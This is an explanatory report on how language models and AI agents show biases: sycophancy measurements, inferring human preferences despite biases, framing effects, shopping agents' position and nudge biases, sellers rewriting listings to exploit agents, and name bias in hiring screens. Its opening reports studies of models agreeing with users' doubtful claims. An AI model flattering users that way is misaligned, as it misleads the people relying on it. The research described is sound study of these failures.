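In a broader and better documented comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to get them to endorse a doubtful claim. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The newest models tested included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the comparison does not cover the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

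Every model became more sycophantic when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The profiles were artificial, but many assistants now store similar information about their users. A developer who tests a model without such information may underestimate how sycophantic it is.

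*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on mental health, describes developers' efforts against such risks as "uneven". It calls for validated measures of sycophancy before release and mandatory, independent monitoring afterwards.

Those measures also need to detect when a model wrongly disagrees with the user. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure does not penalise a model for challenging a true claim, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

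## Telling a mistake from a preference

To avoid both flattering users and contradicting them needlessly, a chatbot needs to know when they are wrong. It can look up the capital of Australia, but often not whether a choice was a mistake. Suppose a woman plans on Sunday to diet all week, then eats a doughnut on Tuesday. An assistant ordering her lunch on Wednesday should choose a salad if the doughnut was a lapse, but another doughnut if she simply likes them.

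The usual method for working out people's goals from their choices is inverse reinforcement learning. A program searches for a reward function, a score for every action in every situation, that would make the observed choices reasonable. It typically assumes that people pick better options more often but sometimes slip, so that the probability of an action $a$ with value $Q(a)$ is

$$P(a)\propto e^{Q(a)}.$$

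This assumption allows for random mistakes but not for bias. Someone who eats a doughnut every Tuesday is not doing so at random, so the program will infer that she prefers doughnuts, even if she regrets eating them.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a program could drop that assumption and learn a person's goals and biases together. The paper models the person as a reward function $R$, which contains what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour, biases included. If $\pi$ is what she would do in every possible situation, then $p(R)=\pi$. The program can observe only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

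Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. It can be proved in one line by choosing a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the goal is. The dieter's week therefore has many explanations, including these four.

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What a helper would order |
|---|---|---|
| Good health | Sensibly, but she gives in to food within reach | Salad |
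| To plan a diet on Sunday and eat a doughnut on Tuesday | Perfectly | Whatever she would have ordered |
| Nothing | By habit, regardless of any goal | Anything |
| Bad health | By aiming at the opposite of what she wants, with lapses | Doughnuts |

Watching her for longer does not help, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, points out that evidence can never change the relative probability of two such explanations, A and B:

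$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The answer then depends entirely on which explanation seemed likelier beforehand. Scientists often favour the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Adding to that program that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does, takes only a line or two, so these absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation that she wants bad health and aims at the opposite is also about as simple as the explanation that she wants good health, because their programs differ by only two minus signs.

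In the last step, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is and why its strength varies. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and centuries of work have not produced a formula for it.

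This is the weakest part of the argument. If people pursue goals imperfectly, a complicated explanation can be the shortest way to generate their complicated behaviour. Simplicity might then slightly favour the sensible explanation. But the version with two minus signs would be almost as simple, and a helper that adopted it would work against her.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even a perfectly rational person's choices fit many reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves her preferences in the same order. Ambiguity about her rationality is more dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI helper does, the person might have a goal for which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

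Looking inside the decision-maker could help tell a mistake from a preference. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read the code to see which estimate it used. To do the same with a human brain, they would first have to work out what each signal represents.

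### A model of temptation

A program can avoid the theorem if its designer limits the planners it considers. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for temptation. Its planners multiply the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ measures the person's impatience. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it can make a person's preference reverse as a reward gets closer.

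Suppose $k=1$. A doughnut is worth 10 when the dieter eats it and −6 one step later, when she regrets it. A salad is worth 2 and then 4. The salad has the higher total, 6 to 4, but it doesn't look better to her when she chooses at the counter.

| Distance from the food | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 10/11 − 6/12 = 0.41 | 2/11 + 4/12 = 0.52 |
| None | 10 − 6/2 = 7 | 2 + 4/2 = 4 |

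A person may sincerely plan to eat a salad and then eat a doughnut instead. Evans and colleagues call people naive if they do not foresee this reversal and sophisticated if they do. In their example, Alice, who is naive, heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Alice's route suggests that she did not set out for a doughnut, because another doughnut shop was nearer her starting point. If she had simply wanted a doughnut and known that the nearer shop was open, she would have gone there.

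Evans and colleagues' program estimated preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one test, a walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long route to the café. A program with no model of temptation inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Their program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to an even split, so the program's main benefit here was that its estimate was uncertain, whereas counting visits would have favoured doughnuts.

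People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. Those who had seen Alice go to the café on two earlier occasions rated temptation as the best explanation for her route. People who had not seen these visits more often thought she preferred the second doughnut shop or did not know that the first was open. The researchers used human judgements as the standard for their program, so agreement between the program and people does not prove that either was right.

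Modeling the wrong bias can be worse than modeling none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a student who allows a month for a paper that she expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that models only impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

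### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias instead of choosing it in advance. They simulated walkers who looked for rewards on small grids. Some were impatient, short-sighted, or wrong about the risk of slipping off course. Half of the types of walker also chose their moves partly at random. A neural network learned how a walker turned goals into moves, and the researchers then searched for the goals that best explained the moves.

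They assumed that each walker planned in the same way on every grid. That assumption alone was not enough to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so they tried two more, each in its own version of the program. One version received the walker's true goals for 7,000 of 8,000 grids. The other first trained the network on simulated rational walkers, then let it adapt to the biased ones. To score each version, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred goals and measured how much of the available reward it collected.

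| What the program assumed | Average share of reward collected |
|---|---|
| Walkers are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Walkers are rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Bias learned from a near-rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Bias learned with the help of known goals | 89.5% |
| Bias learned with neither form of help | 2.6% |

The program without help was the best at predicting what walkers would do. For a rational walker, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the version with a near-rational starting point. But it had learned almost nothing about the walkers' goals, so a developer who checked only its predictions would have chosen the worst program. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns of a similar problem with real data, where a learned reward can mix a traveller's beliefs and constraints with their preferences.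 For example, a commuter who has never heard of the fast road may seem to prefer the slow one.

Learning the bias also introduced errors, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact calculation that assumed perfect rationality did better than the learned planners for every type of walker without random slips, including the biased ones, and collected 88% to 99% of the reward. For two of the types that made random slips, it collected only 9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases. They tested only simulated walkers, and real people's biases may vary more from task to task.

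A program that accounts for a person's bias can sometimes learn more about her preferences than it could if she were rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whatever her goals are, so the program can't infer them from her route. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

### Where the assumptions come from

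People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as an error, and that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The two researchers call these "normative assumptions" and think that a small number of them might be enough for a program to learn the rest.

The choice of assumption determines what the program can learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still discovering what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. Suppose a recommender assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. It can learn to recommend a film that she likes best, but no method can guarantee that it learns how much she likes the others, which matters when her favourite is unavailable.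 It can learn this too if it makes the stronger assumption that she chooses according to the formula for random slips while her estimates of the films become accurate.

A more direct approach is to ask people for their considered judgement. If the dieter later says, on calm reflection, that she wishes she had skipped the doughnut, most people would take that as evidence of a lapse. But in the theorem her statement is only more behaviour, because someone who wanted doughnuts and also wanted to sound disciplined would say the same thing. Trusting her later judgement over her choice to eat the doughnut is therefore a normative assumption, although many people would accept it about themselves.

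Considered judgements can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values. In another experiment, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant can also influence the evidence about what people prefer. For example, a program that shows people manipulative advertisements may infer from the resulting sales that they like the products.

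### Biases that may be worth keeping

Even a developer who could identify every bias would have to decide which ones to remove. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that many cognitive biases are adaptations to particular circumstances. A shortcut can work well in one setting and badly in another, so nobody can say in general whether it is useful. To judge it, a developer has to decide which outcomes are good, which is a value choice.

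They contrast this with social bias, which most people agree should be reduced. For cognitive bias, they describe two policies: remove all of it for the sake of logical consistency, or keep whatever works well in practice. Neither policy produces a neutral machine, and they worry that users who already trust machines too much will believe the machine is neutral. The argument gives developers a good reason to state their standard openly, but it doesn't justify leaving biases alone, because that is also a value choice and the article does not test which biases help.

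*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) gives more evidence that some apparent biases are sensible. One example is a quiz question about whether New York or Rome is further south. People who rely on temperature get it wrong, although temperature is usually a good heuristic, or rule of thumb. Quizzes with many such exceptions made people look overconfident. In an analysis of 130 studies, this kind of overconfidence almost disappeared when the questions were a representative sample.

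The letter task that Grander and colleagues gave to chatbots has the same weakness. The original version used only consonants that, unlike most, appear more often as the third letter of a word than as the first. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested all the consonants, people's estimates closely followed the true frequencies, though they were too high for rare letters and too low for common ones. A model that fails on the letter R may therefore be using a rule that works for most letters.

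Gigerenzer also cites a review by Arkes and colleagues, which found little evidence that framing effects and other inconsistencies make people poorer, sicker or less happy. He accepts that this does not prove such inconsistencies are harmless.

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman offer another defence, known as resource rationality: a sensible person weighs the benefit of a better decision against the time and effort needed to reach it. Suppose a buyer starts from an asking price that is £16 too high. Each round of thought halves the remaining error but takes effort worth £3 to her, and every pound of error would cost her a pound. The first two rounds save her £8 and £4. A third would save only £2, less than the effort is worth, so she should stop after two, with an estimate that is still anchored on the asking price and £4 too high.

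This defence does not apply to a machine that can do another round for a fraction of a penny. It is also of limited help in identifying human errors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it extremely difficult to use in practice, and object that explaining biases as efficient in the environment where people evolved assumes that human goals match what evolution selected for.

### One treatment described in two ways

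Some inconsistencies look like mistakes whatever a person's goals are. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank the rules of rational choice by how widely theorists accept them. The certainty effect violates the rule that people should ignore outcomes that are the same whichever option they choose, but many theorists reject that rule. None rejects invariance, the rule that people should make the same choice under two descriptions if they would recognise them, on reflection, as the same problem. A framing test checks for violations of invariance, so it rests on a more widely accepted rule than a test of the certainty effect does.

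Breaking this rule can leave people worse off by any standard. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most chose a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices had a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected would have given them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When people saw the combined figures, they always chose the better pair. The stakes were imaginary, but a smaller version with real money gave the same pattern.

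Mistakes are harder to tell from preferences in medical treatment, because the wording of the options may carry information. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients survived, and others read how many died.

| Still alive, out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
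|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of people chose radiation when they read the survival figures, and 44% did when they read the death figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors than among patients.

In *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, Gigerenzer (2014) argues that patients can have good reason to respond to a doctor's wording. A patient who is told only that 90% of patients survive an operation still needs to know how many survive without it. The doctor's choice to say "90% survive" rather than "10% die" can hint at the answer. In experiments where the alternative was worse, 80 to 94% of people described the operation in terms of survival. A patient who takes "90% survive" as a recommendation will therefore often be right.

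This explanation does not fit the lung cancer experiment well. Each version gave participants the figures for both treatments in the same terms, so the wording gave no obvious hint about which was better. The explanation also does not justify an AI assistant whose advice changes when a patient copies a figure from a general leaflet, since whoever wrote the leaflet did not know her case. If she is quoting her own surgeon, the wording may be a clue, but the assistant could ask what the surgeon recommends. Limited time does not justify the change either, because a machine can subtract 90 from 100 almost instantly.

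Both sides of the dispute can accept the same remedy, which is to give the survival and death rates together. Gigerenzer advises doctors to do this and notes that framing effects then tend to disappear. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a study in which doctors and patients decided most accurately when they saw survival, mortality and the relative reduction in mortality together. Stating both probabilities also worked best on the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

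An assistant that always recommends surgery and one that always recommends radiation would both pass a test that changes only the wording of the question, but the right choice depends on the patient. Radiation gives a better chance of surviving the first year, and surgery a better chance of surviving five. Someone who wants above all to attend her daughter's wedding next spring might choose radiation, while a parent of young children might choose surgery. Dentella and colleagues are right that removing the bias leaves a value choice, but the developer does not have to make it, because the assistant can ask the patient which chance matters more to her.

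## Shopping agents that choose for the buyer

An assistant can ask a patient which outcome matters most to her, but people use shopping agents partly to avoid such questions. Someone who asks for "a good stapler" leaves the agent to decide what "good" means. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes services that already work this way. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping fills carts and handles routine purchases, and Meta's Muse researches products and buys them once the user approves. That approval is a limited check because, as with the ranked list of flights, the buyer may never see what the agent passed over.

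Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for full delegation. People who compare products tend to give too much weight to whichever feature stands out. Suppose a shopper would buy an excellent coffee machine when the only alternative is a cheap, poor one. If an assistant shows her the excellent machine beside a fairly good one, the difference in price may stand out more than the difference in quality, and she may choose the fairly good machine even though it suits her less. An agent that picks the best machine for her avoids this mistake. The argument assumes that the agent has exact information about her preferences and no biases of its own.

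### A mock shop with shuffled shelves

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested real agents in a simulated online shop called ACES. Each agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers created 500 versions of the page by shuffling the positions, varying the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigning tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Because of the shuffling, if agents chose one position more often, it was not because better products tended to appear there.

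They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product $j$ a score $U_j$ and predicts that the agent will choose it with probability

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}.$$

The score is the sum of separate contributions from the product's row, column, tags, price, rating and reviews. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row instead of the bottom row added 1.224 to the score, which made the odds of choosing the product about 3.4 times higher ($e^{1.224}\approx 3.4$). A product with a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would have a 27% chance in the top row if nothing else changed.

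The published coefficients imply the following shares of sales if all eight products were identical. An agent with no position bias would choose from the top row 50% of the time and from each column 25% of the time.

| Agent | Top row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 51% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 22% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

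All three agents favoured the top row but favoured different columns, so no single position was best for every agent. When Claude Sonnet 4 received the products as a plain text list, its odds of choosing the first item were about 7.5 times those of the last, so the bias did not come from reading screenshots.

For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, an "Overall Pick" tag raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%.

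In a simpler test, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheapest product in 64% of trials, GPT-4o in 26% and GPT-4.1 in 9%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 1% or fewer. These mistakes cost the buyer very little, and most agents made fewer of them when the discount was 10%. Agents had more trouble with small differences in ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick a product with an extra 0.1 stars in 29% of trials, compared with only 7% for its predecessor. Some agents noticed the better offer but rejected it, for example because they thought the low price was a display error.

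### Telling the agent what to ignore and what to want

Allouah and colleagues then told the agents not to let a product's position influence them. In another version, they added that the user was price sensitive. We can compare the results by calculating how much more a seller could charge in the top row without losing sales. If the top row adds $b$ to the score and each unit of log price subtracts $c$, the seller could raise the price by a fraction $e^{b/c}-1$.

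| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard request | 105% | 97% | 40% |
| Ignore position | 80% | 75% | 23% |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | 11% | 7% | −3% |

The largest figures are extrapolations, because the experiment rarely doubled a price, but the pattern is clear. Telling the agents to ignore position left most of the effect in place, while telling them what the buyer cared about removed nearly all of the effect's monetary value. When a request is vague, several products probably look about equally good, so position can decide among them.

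The instruction about price also made Claude Sonnet 4 give ratings less than half their previous weight. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* when they described users to shopping agents. A single sentence, such as one saying that the user was on a tight budget, largely overrode the other considerations. The traveller who has anchored on 400 pounds should therefore expect an agent to give that figure a lot of weight.

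Even a carefully tested instruction may stop working when the developer changes the model. During the ACES research, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row (the top-row coefficient was −0.071), but the official release favoured the top row (+0.586). Although the products were the same, the best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share.

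### Which of these biases are human?

Some of these results resemble how people shop. People also pay more attention to the top of a page and respond to endorsements, and the agents' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for human shoppers. The column preferences and the reversal after the update are harder to attribute to people. All three models learned from large amounts of human writing, but each favoured different columns. ACES had no human participants and did not trace any of the biases to their source.

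Cherep and colleagues gave 17 models 50 pairs of similar products from a simulated shop. They also had 30 people make 1,500 choices between the same pairs. In some trials, one product carried a nudge, a short message such as "This product is a best seller!" The table shows the change in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for people and four of the models.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | With a nudge |
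|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| o3 | +13.4 | +77.6 | +15.2 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues go too far in concluding that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension. Ratings and prices are relevant to a purchase, so a large response to them may be more consistent shopping, especially as the human participants were not buying anything for themselves. Nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did, though one of them, GPT-4.1 Nano, did so because it nearly always chose the first product regardless of the messages.

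The nudges had a much larger effect when the two products had the same price and rating, rising from 13 to 53 points for GPT-5 and from 8 to 48 for o3. No people took part in this version, so it cannot show that the agents responded more strongly than people would. It is also reasonable to use a best-seller label to choose between equally priced products.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offer a better measure of how much such messages matter. They added a sales message to one of two matched products and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. Across seven models, mostly older ones, six kinds of message led agents to choose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A message can therefore decide nearly every choice between equally priced products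 without making the buyer overpay by much.

Their method also avoids confusing position bias with indifference. If each product appears first half of the time, an agent that always takes the first option will choose each product 50% of the time, and so will look indifferent between them.

AI agents sometimes show less position bias than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found this when each person or agent chose independently from a randomly ordered list. But the paper warns that if later agents can see what earlier ones chose, even a small bias could make the whole group settle on whatever happened to be near the top at the start.

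### When the first offer wins

In ACES, all eight products appeared at once. When sellers reply at different times, an agent may also favour the first to answer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market with AI agents buying and selling. For example, a customer's agent searched for a Mexican restaurant with a certain dish and free parking, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, received proposals and paid for an order.

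The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when the search worked perfectly, but their results worsened sharply as the market grew. All the models were severely biased towards the first proposal, so the speed of a reply gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as its quality.

A busy person may reasonably accept the first decent offer to save effort, but that reason doesn't apply to software that can read another proposal in seconds. A bias toward the first decent offer also changes what businesses compete over, since a restaurant could gain more by answering a little faster than by improving its food.

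### Sellers who learn what agents like

Sellers can also change the text that agents read. Allouah and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the shop, the current sales figures and the features of one randomly chosen product, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing anything. For one desk mat, it added "large" to the title and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the start. The mat's market share rose by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, but by only 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

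On average, one rewrite gained 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect. Some of the gain may come from clearer information, which would help buyers, or from a general preference for machine-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed earlier experiments in which models chose between descriptions, and found that the models shared such a preference but did not detectably favour their own writing. ACES did not compare the rewrites with equally clear ones written by people, and only one seller at a time used the method. If every seller used it, many of the gains might cancel out.

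### Profit without an agreement

A platform controls the order of the products, and sellers control the descriptions. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that both can learn to profit from the same bias in an agent without discussing it. The platform notices that it earns more when sellers can pay for high positions, and sellers notice that certain phrases increase sales. Neither has to know why, and each can gain regardless of what the other does. This would be difficult to address under competition law, which usually focuses on agreements or other forms of coordination.

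Affonso tested the idea in a simulation with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The agent was a formula based on published measurements of bias, including those from ACES. It scored a product of quality $q$ and price $p$ as

$$U = 0.15\,q-0.30\,p+B,$$

where $B$ contains the bonuses for position, endorsements and persuasive wording. First place alone was worth 1.30.

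The best product had a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst had a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Affonso measured the benefit to the buyer as quality minus price, so the buyer gained 0.41 from the best product and lost 0.12 on the worst. Without any bonuses, the agent scored the best product only 0.054 higher than the worst. When the worst product was in first place and the best in fourth, the agent was about 3.5 times as likely to buy the worst as the best.

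| Who learned | Change in the buyers' average benefit |
|---|---|
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The two separate effects would add up to a loss of only 17.4%. When the platform ranked products by quality, the sellers' learning helped buyers, because better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more persuasive descriptions. When sellers of worse products could buy the top positions, the same techniques helped them sell those products. The sellers' tactics became harmful only when payment alone determined the order, not when it was one factor in the ranking.

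The size of these losses depends heavily on the formula. In ACES, an extra quarter of a star was enough to offset the top row's advantage with Claude Sonnet 4. In Affonso's simulation, even the difference between the best and worst products offset only about 4% of the bonus for first place. The comparison is rough because star ratings are not the same as quality, but it suggests that quality had unusually little influence on the simulated agent's choices. The simulation also measured losses against a shop that ranks purely by quality, which shops that sell advertising probably don't do.

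The argument about incentives is more convincing than the 37.1% figure. When Affonso replaced the biased agent with one that considered only quality and price, the extra loss from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. The result therefore depends on whether real agents remain biased. When many people use the same agent, a seller who discovers its biases can exploit them in every purchase the agent makes.

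### Tests on newer agents

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer, though not the strongest available at the end of 2026. The agents answered questions about invented facts instead of shopping. Each agent could make three tool calls to search or open a document. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document.

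Putting the misleading document ahead of the correct one increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models. The increase was 15 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 26 for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to be sure whether wrong answers rose or fell. When the models received all the evidence in full at once, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. The two tasks also differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the problem arises while an agent is deciding what to read.

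Opus 5 fits this explanation well. When the misleading document came first, it never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document, but it did in 43% of the trials in which it didn't open that document. A shopping agent with the same pattern might improve if its developer made it open every shortlisted product page before choosing. That would help less with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which adopted the wrong answer in 69% of trials even after opening the correct document.

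Tests with hotels found less position bias. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), the first of five hotels had an advantage of at most 3.7 percentage points on average. Most models were almost neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real hotels in New York. Five small open models chose the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases, but the other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded mainly to the hotels themselves.

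A developer can shuffle the options before the agent reads them, so that no seller systematically benefits from its position in the list. Shuffling does not help a model that always takes the first hotel to choose a better one, because its customers would then get a hotel at random.

Shuffling also doesn't change the agent's own preferences. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, at $393. At a price of about $250 a night, the models acted as if one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth between $68 and $1,071, while most estimates for people range from nothing to about $60. These values changed with the format of the request. When Phi-4 Mini had to reason before answering, its value for an extra point fell from $1,020 to $147.

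Models from the same company can also differ. GPT-5.4 chose as if an extra review point were worth $107, compared with $222 for the smaller Mini version and $500 for Nano, the smallest. A travel company that switched to Nano to save on computing could therefore start booking its customers into more expensive hotels, even though their requests hadn't changed.

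## Job screening by models that many employers share

A job applicant has fewer ways around a biased program if most employers in her field use the same one, whereas a hotel that a shopping agent undervalues can still attract guests who book for themselves. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies reported using AI for hiring.

The best-known failure of automated hiring is an experimental tool that Amazon built to score the CVs of its own applicants. The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026) retells the story from a 2018 Reuters report. Amazon trained the tool on ten years of applications to a mostly male engineering workforce. The tool learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of at least two women's colleges. Amazon tried to neutralise those signals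 but dropped the project because it could not be sure that the tool would not find others. The bias came from past hiring records, much as the program that imitated bail judges learned their errors. But even if Amazon had relied on the tool, the women it marked down could have applied to other companies that judged them differently.

### Changing only the name

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In the largest recent American experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that applications with distinctively White names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to receive a callback than those with distinctively Black names.

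Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this test on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles with the same education and work history, matched them to real advertisements for entry-level jobs, and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting the applicant to a telephone interview. In the table, a positive figure means that the model favoured White or male names, and a negative figure means that it favoured Black or female names.

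| Model | White minus Black callbacks | Male minus female callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 points | −2.12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 points | −0.18 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 points | −0.03 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (2026) | −0.14 points | +0.11 points |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured White or male applicants. The newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black and female applicants. GPT-5.4 Mini showed no significant gap on either measure.

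These averages don't show how often the name changed a decision. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black one. The gap is the difference between those counts, 510, divided by the total of 24,024 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total). About 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of the name's effect cancelled out in the average. Random sampling explains little of this, because the researchers set the models to give their most probable answer every time.

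According to The AI Downside, a 2024 experiment by Wilson and Caliskan compared 554 real CVs under different names against more than 500 job listings. The language models preferred White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names about 11% of the time. These percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. The models ranked CVs by how closely they matched a listing, while those tested by Gao and colleagues answered a question about each applicant, so the reversal that Gao and colleagues found may not extend to every kind of screening software. Gao and colleagues also tested short profiles, switched off reasoning in the models that offered it, and did not include the most capable models available at the end of 2026.

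### Older applicants

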